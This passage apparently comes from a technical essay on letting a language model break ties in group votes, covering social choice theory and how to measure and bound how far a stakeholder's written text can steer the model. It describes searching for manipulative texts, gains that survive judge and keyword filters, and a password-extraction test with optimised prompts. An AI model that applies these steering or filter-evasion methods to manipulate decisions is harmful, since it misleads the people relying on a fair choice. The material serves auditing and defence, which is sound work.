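Fishburn's extension ranks that pair too. For a new set to count as an improvement, the voter must prefer each added option to everything in the old set, and everything in the new set to each dropped option. Going from {a, b, c} to {a, b} qualifies because it adds nothing and drops the voter's worst option. One way to justify the extension is to imagine a chairperson who breaks ties by a fixed ranking that the voters don't know. If the chairperson ranks c first, dropping c helps the voter. Otherwise, the pick stays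 the same.

Another justification assumes that each option has a fixed but unknown weight and that a lottery picks from any set in proportion to the weights. Softmax with fixed logits works this way. But a real language model's logits can depend on the whole list, so removing c could change the logits for a and b. The model might then pick a from the larger set and b from the smaller one, in which case Fishburn's comparison would fail even though nobody had tried to steer the model.

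Brandt and Lederer give an example in which plurality, which counts only first places, fails Fishburn's test. Two voters rank a-b-c, two rank c-a-b and one ranks b-c-a, so a and c tie. If the last voter falsely puts c first, c wins alone, which that voter prefers to the tie. Most familiar rules also fail the test, though the top cycle passes it.

Neither extension ranks {A, D} against {B} for the fourth voter, because this voter prefers D to B and B to A. The false ballot therefore doesn't count as a manipulation under either definition. Brandt and Brill say that a voter's preference here depends on their attitude to risk, and Brandt and Lederer criticise earlier impossibility theorems for relying on a voter who would move from {a, c} to {b}. Leaving the pair unranked is reasonable when nobody knows or controls what happens next, a condition Brandt and Brill state when they justify Kelly's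 extension by saying that the final choice comes from a procedure "beyond the agent's control". If a voter can make D almost certain to beat A, little risk remains, and {A, D} is nearly as good for that voter as {D}.

Voters who know how ties will be broken can have a reason to manipulate even if they can't influence the tie-breaker. *Voting with Ties* (Brandt, Saile and Stricker, 2018) sets out four assumptions about how ties are resolved and what voters know about it, and stresses that voters' ignorance is essential when a chairperson or some arbitrary procedure breaks the tie. If voters know a deterministic tie-breaker, the procedure amounts to a single-winner rule. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem then applies, so with at least three possible winners, only a dictatorship is strategyproof. A voter who can query the same model before the election can learn a good deal about its picks,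 so part of the protection that ignorance provides may be gone before anyone tries to persuade the model.

Rules can also pass these tests by deciding less. *On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions* (Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer, 2021) lets voters rank options as equal and studies rules that use only the number of voters who prefer each option to each other one. If such a rule is Kelly-strategyproof and never returns an option when another is better for some voters and worse for none, its permitted set must include at least one of each voter's favourites. This makes lying on the ballot less useful, but it can also leave the tie-breaker a lot to decide.

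Karmokar, Kumar and Sadhukhan (2026) build beliefs about the later pick into the theory in *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility*. Each voter gives every option a weight for how likely it is to be the final choice, rescales the weights within a set, and values the set by its expected utility:

$$v(X) = \frac{\sum_{x \in X} \lambda(x)\,v(x)}{\sum_{x \in X} \lambda(x)}$$

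Here λ(x) is the weight on option x. Under this formula, the fourth voter prefers {A, D} to {B} exactly when the weight on D is more than 1.5 times the weight on A.

Karmokar and colleagues require a rule to return a set whenever every voter ranks it first among sets. If voters may hold any weights, the only strategyproof rules are random dictatorships, which draw a voter by fixed probabilities and return that voter's favourite. If voters treat all options in a set as equally likely and there are at least four options, a strategyproof rule may instead draw a pair of voters and return both favourites. These results are already restrictive, and they treat the weights as beliefs that a voter brings to the election, whereas a voter who can write to the tie-breaker can change the actual odds.

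### Gibbard's theorem on voting with chance

The alternative is to treat the vote and the tie-break as one procedure. The philosopher Allan Gibbard argued that a rule that allows ties can't be judged manipulable or not without considering how the ties are broken. His *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977) therefore studies decision schemes, such as a vote followed by a lottery, which turn the voters' rankings directly into a probability for each option. A scheme is manipulable if a voter can get a higher expected utility by casting a false ballot, for some set of ballots and some utilities that fit the voter's true ranking.

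He gives two simple schemes that nobody can manipulate. One draws a ballot at random and adopts its first choice. The other draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them using the ballots already collected. In the second scheme, a false ballot can change the result only to the option the voter likes less. Flipping a coin to decide which scheme to use also gives voters no way to manipulate the result.

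Gibbard's theorem shows that every strategyproof scheme is a mixture of this kind, in which each component either depends on a single voter's ballot or restricts the outcome to a fixed pair of options. If there are at least three options, and the scheme never gives any probability to an option that every voter ranks below the same alternative, the scheme must pick a dictator at random. In *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, Lederer (2025) notes that the theorem also implies that if the scheme must treat voters equally and elect any unanimous favourite, each voter must have the same chance of being the dictator. Such a scheme leaves a language model nothing to decide, because the ballot it draws has only one first choice.

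The points rule with a fair coin is not a mixture of this kind, so the theorem implies that someone can manipulate it. The fourth voter in the example can't, but a voter with the same ranking who valued B at 0.4 could, since the coin makes the false ballot worth 0.5. Steering therefore gave more voters a reason to lie under a rule that was already manipulable. With a coin, the false ballot benefits anyone in the fourth voter's position who values B below 0.5. If the paragraph raises D's probability to 0.881, that threshold rises to 0.881.

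Steering can also remove a reason to lie. One of Lederer's schemes elects any option that a majority ranks first and otherwise draws evenly from the options that somebody ranks first. Suppose two of five voters put A first, two put B first, and the last has the same utilities as the fourth voter. If the last voter honestly puts D first, the result is an even draw among A, B and D, which is worth 0.533 to that voter. Falsely putting B first gives B a majority, which is worth 0.6, so the voter gains by lying.

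If a steerable model replaces the draw, and A and B share the remaining probability equally, honesty becomes the better choice once D's probability exceeds about 0.43. Lederer proves that voters have no reason to manipulate the original scheme if the gap between their first and second choices is at least as large as the sum of the gaps between their second choice and each lower one. For this voter, those two amounts are 0.4 and 0.6, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

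### Measuring a lie in votes

All of these calculations need utilities, which ballots don't record. *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) avoids utilities by counting how many extra copies of a voter's honest ballot would produce a result at least as good for that voter as their best lie. A voting rule's manipulation leverage is the smallest number of copies that is enough in every election of a given size, and that remains enough if more are added. If finding like-minded voters is easier than working out a successful lie, a rule with low leverage gives people little reason to lie.

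Leverage differs widely between voting rules. With 101 voters and four options, it is 50 for plurality and 100 for instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places. Borda count, which gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points by position, has a leverage of 2. Borda's leverage is two less than the number of options, however many people vote. Berker and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee lower leverage for electorates of every size if it treats voters equally and gives every option some way to win.

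They break ties with a fixed order and take the worst case over all possible orders. In the four-voter example, the worst order is B, then D, then A. The false ballot produces the tie {A, D}, which D wins under this order. With one extra honest ballot instead, B and D tie on 10 points and B wins. With a second, D wins by 13 to 12, so the lie is worth two votes in this election.

That figure stays at two whether the voter's text can raise D's probability to 0.55 or to 0.95, although the voter has reason to lie only in the second case. Manipulation leverage describes the voting rule and doesn't take the model into account. A group that plans to let a model break its ties therefore also needs the maximum shift, which depends on the model and the texts a stakeholder may write. The maximum shift isn't enough on its own, because it doesn't show how easily a false ballot can change the permitted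 set.

The number of extra honest votes needed to match a lie also depends on the tie-breaker. Suppose the model breaks ties instead of the fixed order, and the paragraph gives D a probability of 0.881 against either A or B. One extra honest ballot then produces {B, D}, which is worth 0.952 to the fourth voter, compared with 0.881 for the lie. A single like-minded voter is now enough to make honesty the better choice, because the fourth voter would rather lose to B than to A.

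## How is the most effective text searched for, and what does the search prove?

Nobody can read the maximum shift off a model, so someone has to search for the text that produces it. Suppose they try n texts from the allowed set $\mathcal{T}$. Then

$$\max_{i \le n}\,\left[\,q_{t_i}(D) - p(D)\,\right] \;\le\; \Delta_D \;\le\; 1 - p(D)$$

In the running example, the sponsor's paragraph gives a lower bound of 0.351 on the maximum shift, and D's baseline of 0.10 gives an upper bound of 0.90. Searching over texts gives only a lower bound, which trying more texts can raise. Lowering the upper bound takes other methods, such as limits built into the procedure.

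Nobody can find the most effective text by trying every possibility. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens allows about 10⁴⁸ ten-token sequences. A search therefore proves more when it succeeds than when it fails. If the best text found moves D by only 0.02, either the model is hard to steer or the search was poor, and that result alone doesn't show which.

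### Access and budget

Search methods differ mainly in how much of the model the searcher can see. A gradient-guided search needs the model's weights to estimate how changing each token would affect the target option's score. It swaps in promising tokens, tests them, keeps the best, and repeats this for hundreds of steps. The result is often gibberish unless the searcher also rewards readable text.

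A tree search only requires submitting texts and observing what the model does, so it works even on models whose weights are private. A second language model writes several candidate texts, the searcher tests each one, and the second model then writes variations on the best few.

One-shot writing uses no feedback. Someone asks a language model for a persuasive addition or a rewrite, and submits whatever comes back.

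Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, compared all these approaches on the same tasks. Their budgets give an idea of the cost.

| Kind of search | What the searcher needs | Budget per target |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided | The model's weights | 300 to 2,000 optimisation steps |
| Tree search | Permission to submit lists and read the rankings | 74 rankings on average, 144 at most |
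| One-shot writing | The option's description | One call to a writing model |

The tree search also used less compute than the other iterative approach. It took about 300 GPU-hours over the whole study, compared with about 400 and 430 for the two gradient methods that ran on every dataset.

### Fifteen methods on the same lists

The benchmark, published in May 2026, concerns generative engine optimisation, the practice of editing one's own content so that AI systems feature it more prominently. A language model receives a request and a list of seven to ten items, mostly products, and ranks them all. The searcher may change only the description of one item, the target. This closely resembles a sponsor describing their own option, except that no vote has approved the items and the model ranks them instead of picking one.

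Nimase and colleagues targeted each of the 729 items in 83 lists in turn. They tested three gradient methods, a tree search, a one-shot suffix (a short addition to the end of the description) and ten styles of one-shot rewrite. The main ranker was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave it each list in the same ten shuffled orders before and after the edit, and used the target's median rank as its score. The normalised gain is the number of places gained divided by the largest gain possible in a list of that length, so moving from last to first scores 1.

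| Method | Normalised gain | Targets moved to first place |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 0.179 | 24% |
| Best one-shot rewrite, combining all the styles | 0.125 | 22% |
| Next five rewrites | 0.079 to 0.105 | 9% to 15% |
| One-shot suffix | 0.053 | 7% |
| Three gradient methods | 0.013 to 0.031 | 0% to 10% |

In a list of ten, a gain of 0.179 is about 1.6 places, and a gain of 0.053 is about half a place. The other four rewriting styles gained 0.02 or less. The tree search's lead over the best rewrite was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

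The tree search and the one-shot suffix used the same writing model, so the 0.125 difference between them comes from the search. One-shot suffixes from a 14-billion-parameter model gained 0.051, no more than those from the 8-billion-parameter default, so a larger writing model didn't replace the search. But the tree search tested an average of 37 candidates per target, and the benchmark has no condition that writes 37 independent suffixes and keeps the best, so it can't separate the benefit of refining a text from the benefit of choosing among many.

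Surprisingly, the methods with the most access did worst. This is probably because the gradient searches optimised their suffixes under their own prompts and were then scored under a different one, whereas the tree search tested its candidates under the benchmark's prompt. The 0.031 figure is therefore not a limit on what gradient searches can achieve. Nimase and colleagues say that a gradient search on the deployed prompt would be the direct test, but they did not run one. Each gradient method also had only one random start, and one of the methods produced valid suffixes for just 30 targets.

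Nimase and colleagues then gave the same edited texts to three other language models. The tree search's texts gained 0.160 on Qwen2.5-14B, 0.187 on Mistral-7B and 0.096 on GPT-4o-mini, and the methods ranked in much the same order on all four models. GPT-4o-mini appeared the hardest to steer, with no method gaining more than 0.099. However, the tree search had tested its candidates only on Llama, and a search run against GPT-4o-mini itself might have found better texts, so the lower bound for GPT-4o-mini is probably looser than the one for Llama.

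The results also varied widely between datasets. The tree search gained 0.32 on the largest dataset, which supplied 399 of the 729 targets, and 0.05 on a set of 30 targets where no method exceeded 0.07. One gradient method gained 0.18 on the largest dataset, but its gain was negative on two others. The headline figures give each of the five datasets equal weight. Weighting each target equally instead would raise the gradient method's average gain from 0.026 to 0.097.

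The measured gain also depended on the evaluation script. Nimase and colleagues took suffixes that StealthRank, a gradient method, had produced and scored with its own published script, and rescored the same texts under the shared procedure. The average gain fell from 0.25 to 0.05, and on one dataset from 0.43 to 0.03. The scripts differ in how they mark up the conversation for the model, format the list and word the request, and the shared procedure also takes the median over ten orders. Nobody tested these differences separately. Part of the original gain may have been luck with the order, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. Each is a lower bound for a different procedure, because the maximum shift depends on the prompt as well as the model, so a group that changes its prompt template has to measure again.

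The main weakness of these results for studying a tie-breaker is that they measure rank rather than the probability of selection. The rankers used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, so each order gives one fixed ranking. With ten orders, a median rank of 1 means that the target came first in at least six. An edit that takes the target from first in five orders to first in six counts as a promotion, while one that takes it from none to five doesn't. The share of orders in which the target came first would be closer to a selection probability, and it can be calculated from the ranks in the study's records. All four rankers are also small or old by late-2026 standards, so the results are weak evidence about the current leading models.

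### Reaching first place and moving probability

The habit of asking whether an output can come first goes back to early work on steering models with prompts. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, borrowed the idea of a reachable set from control theory, the engineering study of how inputs drive a system to a desired state. They start with a fixed piece of text $x_0$ and let a searcher put up to k tokens of any kind in front of it. The reachable set $R^k(x_0)$ contains every output that some such prompt makes the model produce under greedy decoding. A model is k-ε controllable on a collection of texts and desired outputs y if

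$$\Pr\left[\,y \notin R^k(x_0)\,\right] \le \varepsilon$$

With ε = 0.03 and k = 10, for example, prompts of ten tokens or fewer can produce at least 97% of the desired outputs.

Researchers tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b on Wikipedia passages of 8 to 32 tokens, and the target was a single next token. For very short prompts they used a search that builds the prompt backwards from the target, and for longer ones a gradient-guided search. Across 5,000 passages, they found prompts that made the models produce the true next token more than 97% of the time. When the target was one of the model's 75 most likely next tokens, they succeeded at least 85% of the time. When they drew the target from the whole vocabulary, the success rate fell to 46% for Falcon-7b. Some tokens that started among the least likely became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer.

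These results show that a low starting probability offers little protection against someone who can insert arbitrary text. The remaining 54% of random targets may still be reachable, because the algorithm stops when it runs out of attempts. Such experiments therefore give only a lower bound on the reachable set, as Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge. The texts were also unrestricted strings of tokens, which few groups would accept as a description of an option.

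The size of a shift in probability doesn't determine whether an option becomes reachable. In the running example, D needs to overtake A, which starts with four times its probability. A text that adds 1.3 to D's logit raises D from 0.10 to 0.290, but A is still ahead at 0.316, so D is not yet reachable. Adding 1.4 raises D to 0.311 and puts it first. The shifts are almost the same, 0.190 and 0.211, but under greedy decoding only the stronger text makes the model pick D. In a two-option contest, moving an option from 0.49 to 0.51 makes it reachable, while moving it from 0.01 to 0.48 doesn't.

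Reachability is therefore the right thing to measure when the tie-breaker always takes its top option. If the tie-breaker samples instead, the group needs to know the probability of each option. Bhargava and colleagues list control over the whole output distribution as an open problem.

### How the best result grows with the number of tries

Suppose the sponsor has no clever search and simply asks a model for many different paragraphs, then submits the one that works best. If F(τ) is the share of such paragraphs that move D by τ or less, the chance that the best of n moves it further is

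$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses this formula to predict the worst of n unseen queries. If one paragraph in 100 moves D by more than 0.2, the chance of finding at least one such paragraph is 10% in ten tries, 63% in 100 and 95% in 300.

Random tries also allow a kind of proof that optimised ones don't. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, calculate how many random inputs are enough to see every outcome that isn't very rare. With N possible outcomes, the number needed is

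$$m \ge \max\left(N,\ \frac{\ln(\delta/N)}{\ln(1-p)}\right)$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample then includes every outcome whose probability is p or more. The theorem holds regardless of how the model works. Here the two outcomes are "moves D by more than 0.2" and "doesn't". With p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the required sample size m is 368. If none of 368 random paragraphs moves D by more than 0.2, an auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 100 such paragraphs would.

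The guarantee is about typical paragraphs, so a sponsor who wrote 10,000 might still find dozens that moved D further. Cheng and colleagues also stress that the guarantee holds only for the distribution of inputs the experimenter chose, and a sponsor doesn't have to draw from that distribution.

To predict the best of 10,000 paragraphs after testing only 1,000, the auditor has to extrapolate, using a branch of statistics called extreme value theory. Its standard model has a shape parameter that distinguishes heavy tails, where very large values keep appearing, from light tails and from tails that stop at a finite limit (*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, 2026). Probabilities have a tail with a limit, because they can't exceed 1, but a straight line through the highest values would eventually exceed 1.

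Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, avoid this by converting each probability p to a score with no upper limit:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

A probability of 0.10 becomes −0.83, 0.451 becomes 0.23 and 0.99 becomes 4.60. Their Gumbel-tail method, which takes its name from a distribution that often describes maxima, assumes that for high scores the logarithm of the share of texts above ψ falls along a straight line, aψ + b, with a negative. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the sample. The forecast for the best of n texts is the score that one text in n should exceed:

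$$\psi(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

On this line, every tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose that the line passes through a probability of 0.20 for D at 100 paragraphs and 0.30 at 1,000. The factor is then about 0.75, which gives these forecasts:

| Paragraphs tried | D's highest probability | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
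| 100,000 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Each further gain of about 0.1 takes ten times as many tries. A wealthy stakeholder has an advantage over a poor one, but the advantage grows more slowly than the budget.

Jones and colleagues tested the method by using samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Their forecasts of the probability that a model would produce a particular harmful sentence were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. That accuracy is useful for rare disasters but far too coarse for a choice among four options.

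Another of their experiments is a much closer analogue. They generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, and measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose a particular answer to questions with two options. The forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The average error rose to 0.14 when no prompt in the sample had pushed the probability above 0.5, which is when a forecast is most needed. With an error that large, the true shift could easily be 0.17 or 0.45 instead of the 0.31 forecast in the table. The system prompts assigned the model various jobs and personalities, but none argued for an answer.

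The same forecasts can help a searcher decide how to spend a budget. Jones and colleagues compared a cheap writing model with a better one that cost 10 to 100 times as much per prompt. The forecasts correctly predicted which model would find the stronger prompt for the same money 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

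### Where the extrapolation breaks

The method works only if the tail stays straight well beyond the sample and the sample contains the kinds of text that do best. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examine both conditions. They prove that part of the forecast error is noise from having only a few top scores, which usually makes the forecast too high. If the tail bends, the forecast can be too high or too low. If the sample lacks a rare and powerful kind of text, the forecast is too low.

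On real user prompts that a dataset had labeled toxic, the method underestimated the highest probability of an offensive reply for all eleven models tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of more than 60.

They also built a test in which a model guards a password. Most of the prompts are moderately effective attempts to extract it, and 0.32% are texts optimised by a gradient-guided search. A sample of 44 prompts usually contains none of the optimised ones, whereas a deployment of 891 usually contains at least one, which the forecast misses. An auditor who samples ordinary paragraphs faces the same problem, because the sponsor of an option may submit a paragraph found by a search. No forecasting formula can correct for this if the scores of ordinary texts carry little information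 about optimised ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum retrain the model so that its tail is easier to forecast. Their least intrusive version cut the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. The training has to include the rare texts, so someone still has to find them.

Jones and colleagues point out that optimisers, too, have weaknesses: they can get stuck, search the wrong kind of text, or find failures so rare that no ordinary user would cause them. Rarity matters less here, because a stakeholder has every reason to look for a one-in-a-billion paragraph and needs to submit it only once. An auditor has good reason to run both an optimiser and a forecast and report the larger result, but only the optimiser's text, once retested, proves a lower bound. When Nimase and colleagues retested the tree search's texts in new orders, 78% of the targets that had reached first place during the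 search were still first.

### Fixing the allowed edits first

If the rules allow more texts, the maximum shift can only rise or stay the same. The largest shift that a search finds can still fall, because a larger set is harder to explore. Two searches over different sets are therefore not comparable, since the higher score may come from a better method or from rules that allow more texts.

*Humanity's Last Choice* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, October 2026), a proposal for a common evaluation standard, makes this its main criticism of existing benchmarks. Its formula for the best edit takes the maximum over C(x), the set of permitted versions of the original text x. This set plays the same role as $\mathcal{T}$, and any edit outside C(x) is invalid, however well it works.

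They describe permitted edits by the part of the source that changes (such as its wording, claims or paragraph order), the operation (such as inserting, deleting or reordering), and the cue the edit is meant to strengthen (such as authority or prominence). One of their examples permits moving a piece of evidence to the start of a document as long as every other part is left intact. An edit that also dropped a caveat would not be allowed, even if it produced a larger gain.

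The table of fifteen methods compares methods that worked under different limits. The tree search could add up to 60 words of natural product copy and was instructed not to address the AI. StealthRank's suffix was 30 tokens long and could be garbled. The rewrites could replace the whole description and, in some styles, add statistics or quotations, and the benchmark doesn't measure whether the additions are true. The scores show which complete approach did best, but they don't isolate the effect of the search method.

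The benchmark's detection tests show how much it matters which edits are allowed. Nimase and colleagues ran the edited texts through a language-model judge and a keyword filter, each of which flagged about 6% of the unedited descriptions. Any flagged edit reverted to the original text, so it gained nothing.

| Texts | No filter | Judge | Keyword filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, Llama writer | 0.179 | 0.074 | 0.098 |
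| Tree search, Qwen writer | 0.177 | 0.136 | 0.095 |
| Best one-shot rewrite | 0.125 | 0.108 | 0.015 |

The two tree searches produce equal gains without a filter, but when the judge is the filter, one produces nearly twice the gain of the other. The rewrite still produces a gain under the judge, but almost none under the keyword filter. These gains are again lower bounds, because although StealthRank and the tree search were both designed to avoid promotional words, no method tested its candidates against the judge.

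Cheng and colleagues found a similar dependence when they asked three small models for stories at chosen levels of formality. A plain request with four rounds of feedback could not bring any of the models to every level from nearly all starting conversations, but including five examples in the request made this possible for two of them.

Wen and colleagues would also fix the feedback and the budget before comparing search methods, count invalid attempts by a rule declared in advance, and list the kinds of edit that nobody tried. They distinguish model comparisons that use the same edited texts for every model from those that run a new search against each one. The GPT-4o-mini result above comes from a test with shared texts. The proposal contains no experiments, so we don't yet know whether independent groups would apply its categories consistently.

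In the running example, a specification might let D's sponsor write up to 100 words in D's description, require every claim to match the submitted proposal, and forbid instructions to the model. A result such as "the best of 50 tested paragraphs moved D by 0.351" then has a definite meaning, and another team can try to beat it. The group can enforce the rules about the text by reading it, but it can't enforce the limit of 50 tests, because a sponsor with access to the same model can test more paragraphs in private. The measurement is therefore more useful if it reports the best shift for several different numbers of tests.

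## How can a real shift be told from sampling noise?

A tie-breaker that samples its picks gives different counts from one batch of runs to the next, even when nobody has changed a word of the prompt. Suppose D wins 3 of 20 runs without the sponsor's paragraph and 6 of 20 with it. The apparent shift is 0.15, but if the paragraph had no effect, chance alone would put D ahead by that much or more about one time in six. An experimenter can separate a real shift from luck with this procedure:

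1. Before looking at any results, fix the permitted set, the prompt template, the temperature and the number of runs. The template matters because, as the suffix results showed, identical texts can gain five times as much under one evaluation script as under another.
2. Choose a set of option orders in which every option appears equally often in every position.
3. For each order, run the model with the neutral text and with the stakeholder's text, alternating between the two.
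4. Read the option probabilities directly if the interface exposes them. Otherwise, repeat each request many times and count the picks, converting letters back into options.
5. Subtract the neutral result from the other within each order, then average the differences. The average is the estimated shift.
6. If a search found the text, discard the scores from the search and repeat steps 3 to 5 with fresh samples.
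7. Report the shift, the baseline and a 95% interval. If the result covers many decisions, compute the interval by resampling whole lists of options.

### How many runs

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reading the answer token's probability instead of sampling when the model answers with a single token and doesn't reason first. One request per order then gives D's probability without sampling noise. But *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) notes that only a fraction of public interfaces expose these probabilities.

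Even the probabilities a model reports can vary between identical requests. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) examines TypeSafe's Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. On three text-classification datasets, the average total variation distance between the probabilities from identical requests was 0.016 to 0.042, compared with 0.062 to 0.168 when the options changed order. It is therefore worth repeating each request a few times even when the probabilities are visible.

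If the experimenter has to count picks, the 95% margin on the shift is

$$1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

Here p is D's probability without the text, q is its probability with the text, and n is the number of runs in each condition. When p and q are both near 0.25, the margins are as follows.

| Runs per condition | 95% margin | Shift detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.170 | 0.243 |
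| 200 | 0.085 | 0.121 |
| 800 | 0.042 | 0.061 |
| 3,600 | 0.020 | 0.029 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many runs. The values in the last column are larger than the margin because a true shift equal to the margin would reach significance only about half the time. With 200 runs per condition, the sponsor's paragraph has a shift of 0.351 and a margin of 0.08, so its shift is easy to detect.

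Lowering the temperature would reduce the noise, but it would also change the quantity being measured. Near temperature zero, the model in the running example would always pick A without the paragraph and always pick D with it, so the shift would be 1. Miller advises against lowering the temperature unless the purpose is to study the model at the new setting.

A claim about decisions in general needs many decisions as well as many runs. Miller's formula for comparing two models on the same questions also works for one model with and without a text:

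$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_0^2/K + \sigma_1^2/K\right)}{\delta^2}$$

Now n is the number of independent decisions, K is the number of runs of each decision in each condition, and δ is the average shift the test should detect 80% of the time. The true shift varies between decisions with variance ω², and the two σ² terms are the average sampling variances of a single run. In one of Miller's examples, ω² is 1/9, each σ² is 1/6, and there are 198 questions. Raising K from 1 to 10 reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited runs would reduce it only to 6.6, so detecting a smaller difference requires more questions.

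### The same orders in both conditions

An option's position in the list can affect a model's choice as much as the text does. Suppose that D's baseline probability is 0.25 when it is first in the list and 0.05 in each of the other three positions, for an average of 0.10. A paragraph that adds 2 to D's logit raises these probabilities to 0.711 and 0.280, so the average shift is 0.288. If the baseline runs put D first and the runs with the paragraph put it last, the apparent shift would be 0.03. It would be 0.66 if the positions were swapped.

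Rotating the list balances the positions with few requests. For four options, the orders ABCD, DABC, CDAB and BCDA put every option in every position once, so a model that always picks the first item picks each option exactly a quarter of the time. But these rotations leave 20 of the 24 possible orders untested. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested a group of open models on four-option questions in all 24 orders. On average, the models changed their answers to 37.7% of questions across the four rotations and to 47.2% across all 24 orders.

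Removing the letters that label the options doesn't stop answers from changing when the options are reordered. In *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions about videos, an unlabelled list reduced the share of changed answers only from 53.0% to 49.0% on 100 questions. Majority votes over two separate sets of four orders also disagreed on 18.2% of questions, so even a majority vote can depend on which orders the experimenter draws.

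Using the same orders in both conditions removes much of this variation from the difference, but not the randomness of sampling. If D's probabilities with and without the text vary equally across orders and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing them halves the variance of the difference. Miller states a reduction of one third for this case, but his formula gives one half.

### Eight orders against eight repeats

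To measure how much a change of order matters, an experimenter also has to know how often the model changes its answer when the order stays the same. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, made this comparison in October 2026 using 1,700 questions with 4 to 32 options each, of which 1,200 tested graduate-level knowledge and 500 came from a collection of law exams.

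The test covered two versions of Jev, twelve models that other developers built to behave like it, and six models that generate text: Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1-sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GLM-5.3-Flash. Each model answered every question in eight orders: the original, its reverse and six random shuffles. It also answered eight identical requests in the original order. The numbers of requests have to match because every extra request is another chance for the answer to change.

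The table shows the share of initially correct answers that became wrong at least once in the eight requests.

| Models | Eight identical requests | Eight orders |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, two versions | 8.8% to 9.2% | 27.0% to 27.8% |
| Twelve Jev reproductions | 0% to 1.3% | 23.2% to 64.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 32.3% | 35.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 42.1% | 48.0% |

Most of Qwen's losses also occur when the request is repeated unchanged, and reordering adds only 3.6 points, compared with 17.8 and 19.0 for the two versions of Jev. Without the identical requests, Qwen would appear more sensitive to order than Jev. Testing only repeatability would also mislead, because a model can repeat its answers exactly and still be sensitive to order. One of the reproductions gave the same answer to every question in all eight identical requests, yet lost 23.2% of its initially correct answers when the order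 changed.

The result is similar when every changed choice is counted, including a change from one wrong answer to another. Reordering changed Jev's choices about 26 percentage points more often than repetition did, and those of the six text-generating models 2.1 to 7.2 points more often. These six models and both versions of Jev initially answered the same 487 questions correctly. Of those questions, GPT-6.1-sol answered 98.4% correctly in all eight orders, Claude Sonnet 5.5 96.1%, Jev about 85% and GLM 69.6%.

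Ok and colleagues compared matched pairs of requests instead. GPT-6.1-sol gave different answers to 1.7% of questions when asked twice in the same order, and to 1.6% when asked in two different orders. The figures for gpt-6-luna were 16.8% and 21.0%. Across four rotations, gpt-6-luna changed its answer to 34.2% of questions, but repetition alone could produce much of that change.

When Song and colleagues reversed the order of the options, Jev 1.14 changed its choice on 409 of 1,700 questions (24%), but average accuracy would have hidden nearly all of these changes. The model lost 113 correct answers and gained 120, for a net gain of seven, and switched between two wrong answers 176 times. GPT-6.1-sol changed 170 choices, for a net gain of six correct answers. Across all eight orders, the accuracy of each version of Jev varied by about 1.5 points.

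An average shift can mislead because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. If a text raises the probability of the target option by 0.3 in half of a company's decisions and lowers it by 0.3 in the other half, the average shift is zero. The experimenter should therefore look at the shift in each decision as well as the average.

Song and colleagues don't claim to have isolated the cause of the order effect. They moved each option's label along with its text, so their experiment can't separate a preference for labels from a preference for positions. They also requested low reasoning effort from the text-generating models. No interested party wrote any of the text, so the study is evidence about background noise in a tie-breaker, not about steering.

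### Retesting the winning text

Chance usually inflates the score of the best-scoring text in a search. Suppose 100 texts have no effect, and an experimenter scores each on 50 runs against a known baseline of 0.25. Each score has a standard error of 0.061. The largest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5 standard errors, so the best text will appear to shift the probability by about 0.15.

When the texts have real effects, the overstatement is smaller. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive its expected size for normally distributed effects and errors. In simplified notation, it is

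$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}\;\kappa_K$$

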